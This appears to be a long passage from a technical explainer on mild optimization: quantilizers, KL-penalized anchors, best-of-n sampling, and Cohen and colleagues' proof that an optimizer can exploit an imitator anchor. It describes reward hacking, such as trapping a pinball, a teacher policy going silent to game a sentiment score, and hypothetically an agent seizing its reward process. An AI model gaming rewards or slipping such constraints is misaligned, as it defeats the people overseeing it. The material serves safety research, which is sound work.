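At q = 0.4, the quantilizer earns a true reward of 1.95. With the same anchor and rewards, a policy under a KL penalty earns at most 1.44 at any β. The quantilizer does better here because it uses only the order of the scores. If the exploit scored 5,000 instead of 5, the quantilizer would choose as before, while a policy under any ordinary KL penalty would give the exploit every time.

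The lower rows show a danger described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents. It compares the fraction to a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned but also raises the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. The proxy reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that column would keep changing the fraction in the same direction.

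### The guarantee, and why no other strategy beats it

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. The quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is at most π₀(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ π₀(a)·c(a)/q = E_π₀[c]/q

If the base distribution has an average hidden cost of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average hidden cost of at most 0.1. To calculate this bound, the developer needs to know only the base distribution's average hidden cost, not which actions are harmful. The quantilizer reaches the bound in the worst case, when all the harm lies in the top fraction q. This happens with the exploit, which has a hidden cost of 5 and a 1% probability under the base distribution. The base distribution's average hidden cost is therefore 0.05, and at q = 0.1 the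 quantilizer's is ten times that, or 0.5.

No strategy with the same maximum density ratio can guarantee a lower average cost than the quantilizer does. Take any strategy S, and let t be its largest density ratio, reached at some action a*. Suppose an adversary who knows S can assign hidden costs freely, as long as they average k under the base distribution π₀. The adversary can put the whole cost on a*, making it k/π₀(a*), which gives S an average cost of S(a*)·k/π₀(a*), or t·k. A strategy whose largest ratio is 1/q therefore can't guarantee an average cost below k/q, which the quantilizer already guarantees. A strategy that sometimes acts outside the base distribution's support can't guarantee any limit, because the adversary can make those actions arbitrarily costly without changing the average under π₀.

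Of all the policies that stay under the same cap, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward, because it gives the highest-reward action its maximum probability, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, for example, the KL-penalized policy gives the exploit about 25 times as often as the anchor does. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio gives the exploit as often as the KL-penalized policy does, but gives the careful answer the rest of the time, so its proxy reward is 2.74 instead of 2.47.

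Taylor proved these results, and Carey (2019) extended them in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Some designs choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to people. Carey concludes that these designs have no guarantee when actions form a continuum, like the angles of a robot's arm, because the base distribution then gives each exact action a probability of zero.

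### When the proxy can also be too low

The proof needs hidden costs that are never negative, so it assumes that the proxy reward never undervalues an action. Carey relaxes this assumption in a "robust reward problem", where the true reward for each action in a set is the sum of an explicit reward U, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward I. The developer doesn't know I, but knows what range its values lie in and that it averages at least −k over a distribution of human demonstrations. The reasoning is that teachers may forget to put something into the reward, but their behavior should still show it. A strategy's guarantee is its average true reward under the worst hidden reward that fits these conditions.

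If hidden reward can't exceed some limit b, quantilizing gives the best guarantee:

E[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − (k + (1 − q)·b)/q

With b = 0, this is Taylor's result. Even a small b weakens it, because unmeasured benefits in common actions can hide unmeasured harm in the top-scoring ones. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, raising b from 0 to 0.01 increases the largest possible loss from 0.1 to 1.09.

Now suppose hidden reward has a floor of −b but no ceiling. An optimizer can then promise the highest proxy reward minus b, and an imitator can promise the demonstrations' average proxy reward minus k. For any strategy in between, an adversary can choose hidden rewards that hold it to a weighted average of two such figures, so one of the extremes always has the best guarantee. (Carey's theorem, as worded, puts every strategy below both figures, which can't be true of the optimizer when its promise is the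 higher one. The proof supports the weaker claim, which is enough.)

If hidden reward has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose a pharmacist tells the customer to call an ambulance in one of every thousand answers. That answer has a hidden reward of 999, and every other answer has a hidden reward of −1, so the pharmacist's average is zero. A quantilizer whose proxy ranks the ambulance answer low never gives it, and so gets −1 on every answer. Multiplying all the hidden rewards by a million leaves the pharmacist's average at zero but lowers the quantilizer's to −1 million.

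Which case applies depends on the task. An agent with wide powers can do enormous good or harm that nobody measures, which favors imitation. A ceiling on hidden benefits is more plausible for a narrow task, where the instructions and demonstrations together cover nearly everything that matters. Even then, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 10k to the largest possible loss, so it improves the guarantee only if the average proxy reward rises by more than that.

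### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the proxy reward was deliberately misleading:

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned over and fell | 3,835 |
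| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

In each game, Carey ranked the recorded human attempts by proxy reward and trained networks to copy only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. For comparison, one network copied all the attempts, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy reward.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results.

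Video Pinball was also the only game where the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee, since the hidden penalty there could only lower the score. One likely reason for the poor result is that the top 1% of 380 games is about four, which is very little for a network to learn from. In Hopper, the top 1% contained 38 attempts. Lowering q didn't reliably raise the proxy reward in Video Pinball, so the networks apparently failed to reproduce the play that Carey had selected. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few examples may be far from one.

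### How the guarantee weakens over many steps

Carey's quantilizers ranked whole attempts. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately can go much further from the base distribution.

Suppose a trader sells heavily on half of all days, deciding each day independently, and that twenty such days in a row would crash the market. The trader would cause a crash in about one in a million runs of twenty days. If heavy selling has the higher proxy reward each day, an agent that quantilizes daily with q = 0.5 sells heavily every day and always causes the crash. Quantilizing only doubles the probability of heavy selling each day, but over twenty days the doublings multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. An agent that applied q = 0.5 once, to complete twenty-day plans, would cause the crash at most twice in a million runs. However, it would gain far less proxy reward and would need a way to sample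 and score whole plans.

As MIRI notes, Taylor had already shown that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. But daily quantilizing is safe when each day's hidden cost depends only on that day's action. If the trader's average cost is 0.001 per day, the trader's total over the twenty days is 0.02, and the agent's is at most 0.04.

Developers can also cap how often the agent visits each state relative to the base policy. These frequencies are part of the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state over a whole run. If no state becomes more than C times as common, the same proof as before shows that any hidden harm attached to individual states grows by a factor of at most C. In a small environment with known rules, linear programming can find the best policy under this cap. The guarantee covers only harm that can be identified from the state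 description.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies environments where some states display a false reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper's simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. If 0.1% of the states are false, this agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result depends on high rewards being common. At the best threshold, about 0.97, at least 3.2% of the states qualify, so at most about one in 32 of those is false.

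Most tasks don't let an agent stand still and collect reward. Sampling at random from high-scoring policies wouldn't solve this, because many of those policies may collect their reward from the same false state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues therefore gather states into groups that don't overlap, each with a policy that earns an average reward of at least δ from its group. The agent picks a group with probability proportional to its size and follows that group's policy. If m of the N states in these groups are false, the loss per step is at most

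1 − δ·(1 − m/N)

An agent that spends most of its time traveling between rewards can meet only a low δ. At δ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of at least 0.9, which is barely better than no guarantee. The researchers present this agent as a theoretical device because it would have to evaluate every fixed policy in advance.

They tested simple quantilizers on a grid of 25 tiles, where one false tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four real goal tiles, each worth 0.9, a standard learning algorithm settled on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. The quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, about what an agent would get by picking one of these five tiles at random. With a single goal tile and the theory's recommended threshold, the quantilizer averaged only 0.05. High rewards were too rare in that grid for the theory's assumption to hold.

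### Candidates for the base distribution

Everitt and colleagues' agents chose uniformly among high-scoring tiles, which worked when real goals outnumbered the false one. Outside a small grid, there is no reason to expect a uniform base to favor safe outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that quantilizers with a uniform base tend to seek power, defined as keeping many options open. In their version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. For any goal that makes a quantilizer favor death, swapping the values of the outcomes gives two goals that make it favor survival. More generally, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many versions of any goal make the quantilizer favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller. The theorem also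 covers agents that maximize and agents that accept anything good enough.

The result counts possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. It also depends on the uniform base, under which Pac-Man stays alive in two-thirds of outcomes. With a base taken from human behavior, seizing power could be very rare, and a quantilizer with any goal could make it at most 1/q times as common. MIRI gives a similar reply to the worry that an agent with a limited goal might build a maximizer to achieve it, saying that a quantilizer would seldom use that strategy if people would find it bizarre. But engineers build optimizing software every day, so delegating to an optimizer may not be rare in a realistic human base. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

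Human demonstrations are easier to trust, but they are scarce. After n independent demonstrations without a disaster, a developer can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. Carey's 3,835 Hopper attempts would put that limit at 0.0008, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause a disaster in up to 8% of its attempts. To bring the quantilizer's maximum rate below one in a thousand, the developer would need about 300,000 demonstrations without a disaster.

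A developer can train a generative model to predict what people do, describe the task to it, and use its outputs as the base distribution. The model can supply as many samples as the developer has the compute to generate. The guarantee then depends on how much harm the model's outputs would cause, which may be more than the people it learned from would cause.

A different problem arises when the model can predict someone's choice almost perfectly, because the quantilizer then has little variety to select from. Suppose the model gives the expected choice a probability of 99.9%. Even if all the alternatives score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still makes the expected choice 90% of the time. Developers could restore some variety by asking what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances, for example if the options had come in another order or an unrelated word had just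 come to mind. People often miss a good plan only because they didn't happen to think of it, and small changes like these could bring it up. But changes can also make choices worse if they alter something the choice should depend on, such as the temperature of the room when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

### Does selection add enough to the model?

Even when the generative model's outputs vary widely, quantilizing may add little to what prompting the model can already do. At q = 1, the agent does what a capable person might do, which is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and just as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Lower values of q select less typical outputs. If a developer asks for the work of an outstanding biologist, those outputs might come from the model imitating a better biologist than any now living, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.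 Prompting the model for a more capable expert has the same drawback, so quantilizing doesn't remove the tradeoff between power and safety.

Taylor, however, meant the quantilizer as a safer substitute for a maximizer, which would search for the highest score regardless of what people do. Its usefulness depends on how often the base distribution completes the task (probability s) and how often it causes a disaster (probability p). If the proxy reward ranks successes at the top, setting q equal to s is enough for the agent to succeed almost every time, and the probability of disaster is at most p/s. If people complete a task once in a thousand attempts and cause a disaster once in a million, the agent's risk of disaster is at most one in a thousand. If they would complete the task only once in a billion attempts, the same disaster rate gives a bound above 1, which is no protection. Quantilizers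 are therefore best suited to tasks that some people can already do, at least occasionally, without much risk.

A more technical objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. In a numbered list of samples from the base distribution, one of the first few hundred will almost certainly be in the top 1%, and an optimizer can point to it with only a few bits more than 6.6. Conversely, if the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that fits in n bits has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q somewhat below that does at least as well. Few safety researchers would trust a powerful optimizer merely because its output was short, so by this argument they shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

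The two agents may be equally good at reaching the goal without being equally dangerous. The second half of the argument assumes a base that favors short descriptions, under which a short program that builds a maximizer would be fairly common. Under a human base, a harmful plan can be easy to describe and still be something that almost nobody would do. In the first half, an optimizer chooses from a list of things that people might do. If the list is fixed, the optimizer always makes the same choice, and that choice could have a huge density ratio. If the agent draws a new list each time, it is using a method that developers already use.

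### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the anchor model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. A comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. An answer can be returned only if it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n times its probability under the anchor. The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, so best-of-100 has the same bound on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

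At the same maximum ratio of 100, best-of-100 picks slightly worse answers on average than the quantilizer. Its winner averages the 99.0th percentile of the anchor's answers, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer, and falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. A developer can get closer to the quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random among the best ten, which keeps the maximum ratio at 100.

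The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula when no two answers tie. Let u be the share of the anchor's answers that score below the winner. Under the anchor, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio. The average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 100 this is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound and also bounds other divergences. Its bound for Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL, implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 49 at n = 100, about half the quantilizer's 99.

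With a limited set of answers, the true KL can be much lower than the formula gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the two in small examples, where the true KL levels off as n grows. The same happens with the chatbot's four answers. Best-of-100 gives the exploit 63% of the time, at a true KL of 2.6 nats. At n = 1,000, it gives the exploit almost every time and the true KL levels off at 4.6 nats, although the formula gives 5.9. A developer who tracked only the formula would think the policy was still moving away from its anchor long after it had settled on the exploit.

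A larger n can make the answers worse, just as a smaller q can. Huang (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can be optimal if the model gives good answers often enough, but that a large n leads to reward hacking. The paper's alternative accepts or rejects samples and doesn't degrade as n grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this method's policy as a linear reweighting of the anchor, whereas a KL penalty reweights it exponentially. In the four-answer example, multiplying the anchor probability of each of the first three answers by its reward minus 0.43 gives probabilities that add up to one, and the fourth answer stays at zero. The exploit then gets under 5%, compared with 25% under the KL penalty at β = 1.

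Soft best-of-n approximates the KL-penalized policy by sampling. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with weights that rise exponentially with reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL distance between soft best-of-n and the KL-penalized policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Soft best-of-n therefore shares that policy's sensitivity to very high scores.

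Sampling is practical at q = 0.01, where each answer takes about a hundred draws. At q = one in a million, each answer would take about a million draws, and training a network to quantilize directly would take less compute. According to a comment in the Forethought newsletter, how to train such a network is an open problem. Carey's method of copying the best demonstrations is one attempt, but a trained copy can exceed the cap wherever it makes mistakes.

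### Mild optimization without a trusted base

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing its score as high as possible, and it doesn't always need a trusted base distribution. The oldest version is satisficing, where an agent accepts any action that scores above a threshold. A similar rule accepts any action that scores within, say, 20% of the best. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this rule could help in a boat-racing game where a learning agent circled forever hitting the same targets, because circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race. But a threshold doesn't cap the density ratio. If only exploits score above the threshold, the agent always chooses an exploit, however rarely people would.

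Soft optimization adds randomness, often by choosing actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. This amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform anchor, so an outcome becomes more likely when more actions lead to it. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With many actions, a soft optimizer almost always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that samples uniformly over the two states ends up there half the time.

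Aspiration-based designs set a target for the expected score and give the agent no reason to exceed it. This removes the pressure toward extreme scores but doesn't determine how the agent reaches the target. If the chatbot's target is an average proxy reward of 2, it can reach it by always giving the careful answer, or by giving the plain answer eight times out of nine and the fourth answer once. The anchor never gives the fourth answer, and nobody has checked it. To rule out the second option, the designers need another criterion, such as a penalty for side effects or closeness to a policy they trust.

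## Is a model of trusted humans as safe an anchor as the humans themselves?

A developer may want to keep a policy close to people they trust, but training requires the anchor's probability for every action the policy takes, and nobody can supply those numbers for a person. Developers usually substitute an imitator, a model that has learned to predict what the trusted people would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution can remove most of the anchor's protection, even when the imitator predicts as carefully as any predictor could. Their paper appeared in 2024 and in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025.

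### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality: if two towns each lie within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. KL divergence doesn't obey it. Call the trusted policy τ, the imitator π₀ and the trained policy π. For any positive ε, however small, it is possible that

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε and KL(τ‖π₀) ≤ ε, but KL(π‖τ) = ∞

One action is enough for the proof, such as emptying a client's bank account. The trusted person (τ) never does it. The imitator (π₀) does it with probability ε/2, where ε ≤ 1, and the trained policy (π) behaves exactly like the imitator, so KL(π‖π₀) is zero. The person always refrains and the imitator refrains with probability 1 − ε/2, so KL(τ‖π₀) is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under τ.

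At ε = 0.01, the imitator is only 0.005 nats from the person, but it empties the account one time in 200. A policy allowed a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator could empty the account every time.

Imitators make this kind of error because standard training reduces KL(τ‖π₀) by raising the probability of whatever people did in the data. Like the forward-KL penalties discussed earlier, this divergence barely increases when a model gives a little probability to things that people never do. Those small probabilities matter most for an anchor because they determine how heavily the worst behavior is penalized.

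### An imitator that considers every program

One might hope that a good enough imitator would make these errors too small to matter. Cohen and colleagues examine this hope with an idealized Bayesian imitator. It starts with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a prior weight. After every action it observes, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Its own prediction ξ is the weighted average of the models' predictions:

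ξ(a | history) = Σ w(ν | history)·ν(a | history)

Here ν is a candidate model and w is its current weight.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, includes in its list every model that a computer program can express. It gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but it is a standard ideal of open-minded prediction.

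Its measure of simplicity is description length, K(x), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x. A string of a million zeros has a short description, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly doesn't.

### The price of a near-optimal policy

Suppose this imitator has observed trusted people for a long time and now serves as the anchor for an agent that maximizes a proxy reward U. Then some event E happens for the first time. Let v be any value below the highest expected reward that the agent could still obtain. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy π earns more than v while its divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the agent's life, satisfies

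KL(π‖ξ) < Δ·log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) + d

The constant d is the length of general-purpose code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. Since log 2 nats is one bit, the policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most its description length in bits. The theorem as printed divides by log 2, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports. The formula has no term for how the trusted people would behave after E.

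For any program s that predicts the person's actions, there is a second program that runs s until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and predicts that the person will follow it. The second program is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before then can change the ratio of their weights.

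Every program on the list has a twin of this kind, so when E happens, the twins together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. From then on, they all predict the same near-optimal policy. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that policy gives it. The log of the density ratio is then at most Δ·log 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

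This proof bounds the density ratio, so a stricter measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Even a cap on the ratio allows the near-optimal policy if the cap is above 2^Δ.

Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, the size of about 125 characters of text. The policy then diverges from the imitator by 693 nats, which averages 0.0007 nats per token for an agent that writes a million tokens over its life. A limit of 0.05 nats per token would allow about 70 times the divergence the switch needs. The agent can also save its whole allowance for the switch by copying the imitator until E happens.

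This matters because an agent can get high reward by doing something bad. Cohen and colleagues worry especially about agents that could guarantee themselves maximal reward by taking over the process that delivers it. K(U), the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function U, is small because the program only has to add up the rewards.

The term K(v·ξ(history)) is harder to interpret. It arises because the search needs a stopping point and can compute a policy's value only multiplied by the probability of everything observed so far. If that probability is around 2^(−1,000,000), a program needs perhaps 35 bits to specify the exponent and a few digits of precision. The term grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length, which is far too slow to offer protection.

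### Why more data hardly helps

In the formula, more data matters mainly through K(E). The agent needs an event that has never happened before, and the simplest such event becomes harder to describe as the agent's history gets longer. More observations also help the imitator predict people better, so a developer might expect that a larger KL budget is acceptable, but that improvement matters less in the formula.

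Finding a simple event that has never occurred becomes harder over time, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as the events. Step ten million, for example, is unprecedented until it arrives, and describing it takes only a few bits.

This result is less practical than it looks, because the simplest future event may be extremely far away. An agent that has run for three million steps would have to more than triple its age to reach step ten million, and the slowest growth in the theorem relies on much longer waits. An agent with a fixed lifetime can't always wait that long. But new events also happen in ordinary life. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from enormous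 datasets.

They conclude that developers who use an imitator to restrain a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation. The agent exploits the same open-mindedness that helps the ideal imitator predict.

### The silent teacher

The teacher experiment described earlier tested whether a real anchor has the same weakness. The anchor was the pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and an empty reply scored 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so the teacher could fit many into an episode.

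At each token, the teacher's network set what fraction of its remaining budget to use. With a total of 20 nats, the teacher used some of the budget early to go silent and some to switch from double to single line spacing. Both changes used budget only once, and the new spacing made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, the teacher had too little budget to change the spacing and couldn't make the student's silence reliable, but it still used almost all of its budget to move toward silence.

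The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the first policy won.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against the anchor | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the anchor | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against the 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The policy with more room to optimize was simpler and worse, and this pattern is clear because the margins of error are only between two and five percentage points.

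If a policy always does something and is within 10 nats of its anchor, the anchor must do it at least once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher is further from human teachers than from the model. But they are guessing about human behavior, not measuring it. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of text, in which transcripts with blank lines may be more common than silent teachers.

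The argument for the theorem has four steps: an open-minded imitator gives some probability to things people would never do, an optimizer can amplify that probability, simple behavior is especially hard for the imitator to rule out, and near-optimal policies are simple. The experiment illustrates the amplification well. It also fits the claim about simple behavior, since staying silent added almost no penalty once it had begun, but the experiment had no equally rewarding complex behavior for comparison.

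The experiment doesn't test the last step, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence probably did maximize the reward, but it is simple for other reasons, whereas a plan to seize control of a reward system would be simple only when described as "whatever gets the most reward". The experiment also had no unprecedented event and only one anchor, so it provides no evidence about the effect of more training data.

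### Is a language model anything like a Solomonoff inductor?

The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an algorithm nobody can run, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that the algorithm is just a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they roughly favor short programs, as Solomonoff induction does.

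The reply shows that better prediction doesn't solve the problem by itself, but not that today's networks have the particular flaw described in the proof. The proof relies on every program having a twin, such as "a person until E, and an optimizer afterwards," and a network of fixed size need not reserve probability for one.

Computation is an even larger difference. In the proof, the twin programs search for a near-optimal policy for as long as it takes. A real network has to predict each action with limited computation. If it can't work out the plan, it won't assign the next step a high probability, and the policy will keep being penalized for departing from the network's predictions. Silence avoided this problem because the next line of a silent conversation is easy to predict. More capable anchors could predict more complicated plans, so the theorem should become more relevant as models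 improve.

Training also has to find the policy. A reinforcement learning run that learns from its own samples will never sample a behavior with a probability of 2^(−1,000), unless it reaches it in smaller steps, as the teacher did. An agent that can plan ahead doesn't have to find the behavior by chance. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it.

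Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation. They also reject the argument that an imitator could come to predict optimal behavior in a few special contexts and human behavior in the rest, calling such a model "curiously cumbersome."

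That seems to contradict the theorem, whose proof relies on models almost exactly like these. Both papers can be right, because a cumbersome model still has some small weight. If Δ is 100 bits, the twins hold at least one part in about 10³⁰ of the weight. Even if they held no more than that, someone who only samples from the imitator would never see them act. But an optimizer allowed to diverge from the imitator by 69 nats (about 100 bits) could follow them every time. On this reading, the danger comes from optimizing against an imitator that would be harmless if people only used its predictions.

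### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The pessimistic imitator in that paper also weighs many models of the person. It ranks them by current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives, rather than an average. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

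Suppose three models remain for the chatbot from the earlier sections, and model A happens to describe the trusted person exactly:

| Answer | A (weight 50%) | B (weight 30%) | C (weight 20%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 50% | 65% | 58% | 50% |
| Careful | 40% | 49% | 33% | 41.3% | 33% |
| Exploit | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Ask the person | | | | 0% | 17% |

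With the proxy rewards used before (1, 2 and 5) and β = 0.5, a policy anchored to the average gives the exploit 85% of the time, while a policy anchored to the minimum never gives it. One bad model is enough to make an action possible under the average, whereas the minimum permits only actions that every model permits.

The general proof takes one line. Let μ be the true model of the person and ν the pessimistic imitator. If μ is among the models that remain, then ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a, because a minimum can't exceed any of its members. Therefore

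KL(π‖ν) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/μ(a)) = KL(π‖μ)

Any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. The same inequality holds for the density ratio of each action, so a quantilizer that used this imitator as its base distribution would also keep its guarantee.

The proof depends on μ staying among the remaining models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that if μ starts with prior weight w, the probability that it is never removed is at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the anchor safer but requests for help more frequent.

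This also changes what happens after an unprecedented event. The twin programs may well be among the remaining models, but their predictions then differ from those of the model of the person, which lowers the minimums and makes the imitator ask. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### What the remedy costs

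A policy that always acts can't match an anchor whose probabilities add up to less than one. In the example they add up to 0.83, so every such policy is at least log(1/0.83), or about 0.19 nats, away from the anchor. Over a hundred decisions like this, the total would be at least about 19 nats, even if the policy did nothing to gain reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, ideally handing the decision to a person.

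In a long output, the imitator might almost always ask at some point. If the minimums add up to 0.95 at each token, it has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of finishing a 200-token answer without asking. Asking about whole decisions would be more practical than asking about single tokens.

The requests become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cumulatively added up after being cubed, the expected total is finite even over an infinite future. They tested the imitator on a toy problem in which it chooses restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, which is about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client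 quit.

The proven bound is much weaker than this result. If all the models start with equal weight, it limits the total for the toy problem to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The researchers call the bound's dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved.

Asking can also make rare events more likely. At each step, the imitator is at most as likely as the person to take a given action itself, but if it asks instead, the person may take that action. The action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the person alone, where θ is the probability of asking. These factors multiply over time, so the bound for events over a long period is loose. As an event becomes rarer under the person, the bound falls only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of its rarity.

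All these results assume that one of the candidate models describes the person exactly. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the imitator, defends this assumption on the grounds that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, however, write that some mismatch between a person and a computational model is inevitable, and they hope that a nearly correct model will also make disasters unlikely. Developers would also have to choose α, which requires estimating the true model's prior weight, and the researchers have no general advice on how to make that estimate.

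Such an anchor also limits performance. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues is that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another is that people can often judge a result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A penalty for steps people wouldn't take could therefore block good results along with bad ones.

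Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, describing their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance." A KL budget does leave some room to outperform the person. With 20 nats, a policy can always do what the person would do only once in 485 million attempts, and the best of that many attempts could be very good, but the policy still can't take an approach that no person would ever try.

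The limit also depends on whom the imitator copies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on almost all written text rather than on one person's behavior. Imitation can then lead beyond human ability, particularly when a model has fast search, external tools and millions of copies that communicate with one another. Copying so many people reduces the loss in performance, but it weakens the guarantee, which would apply relative to everyone who wrote the text and not just to the people a developer trusts.

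### Approximating the imitator with several models

The pessimistic imitator is intractable, and no published experiment seems to have used one as the anchor for training a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might substitute for the list of plausible models. They hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

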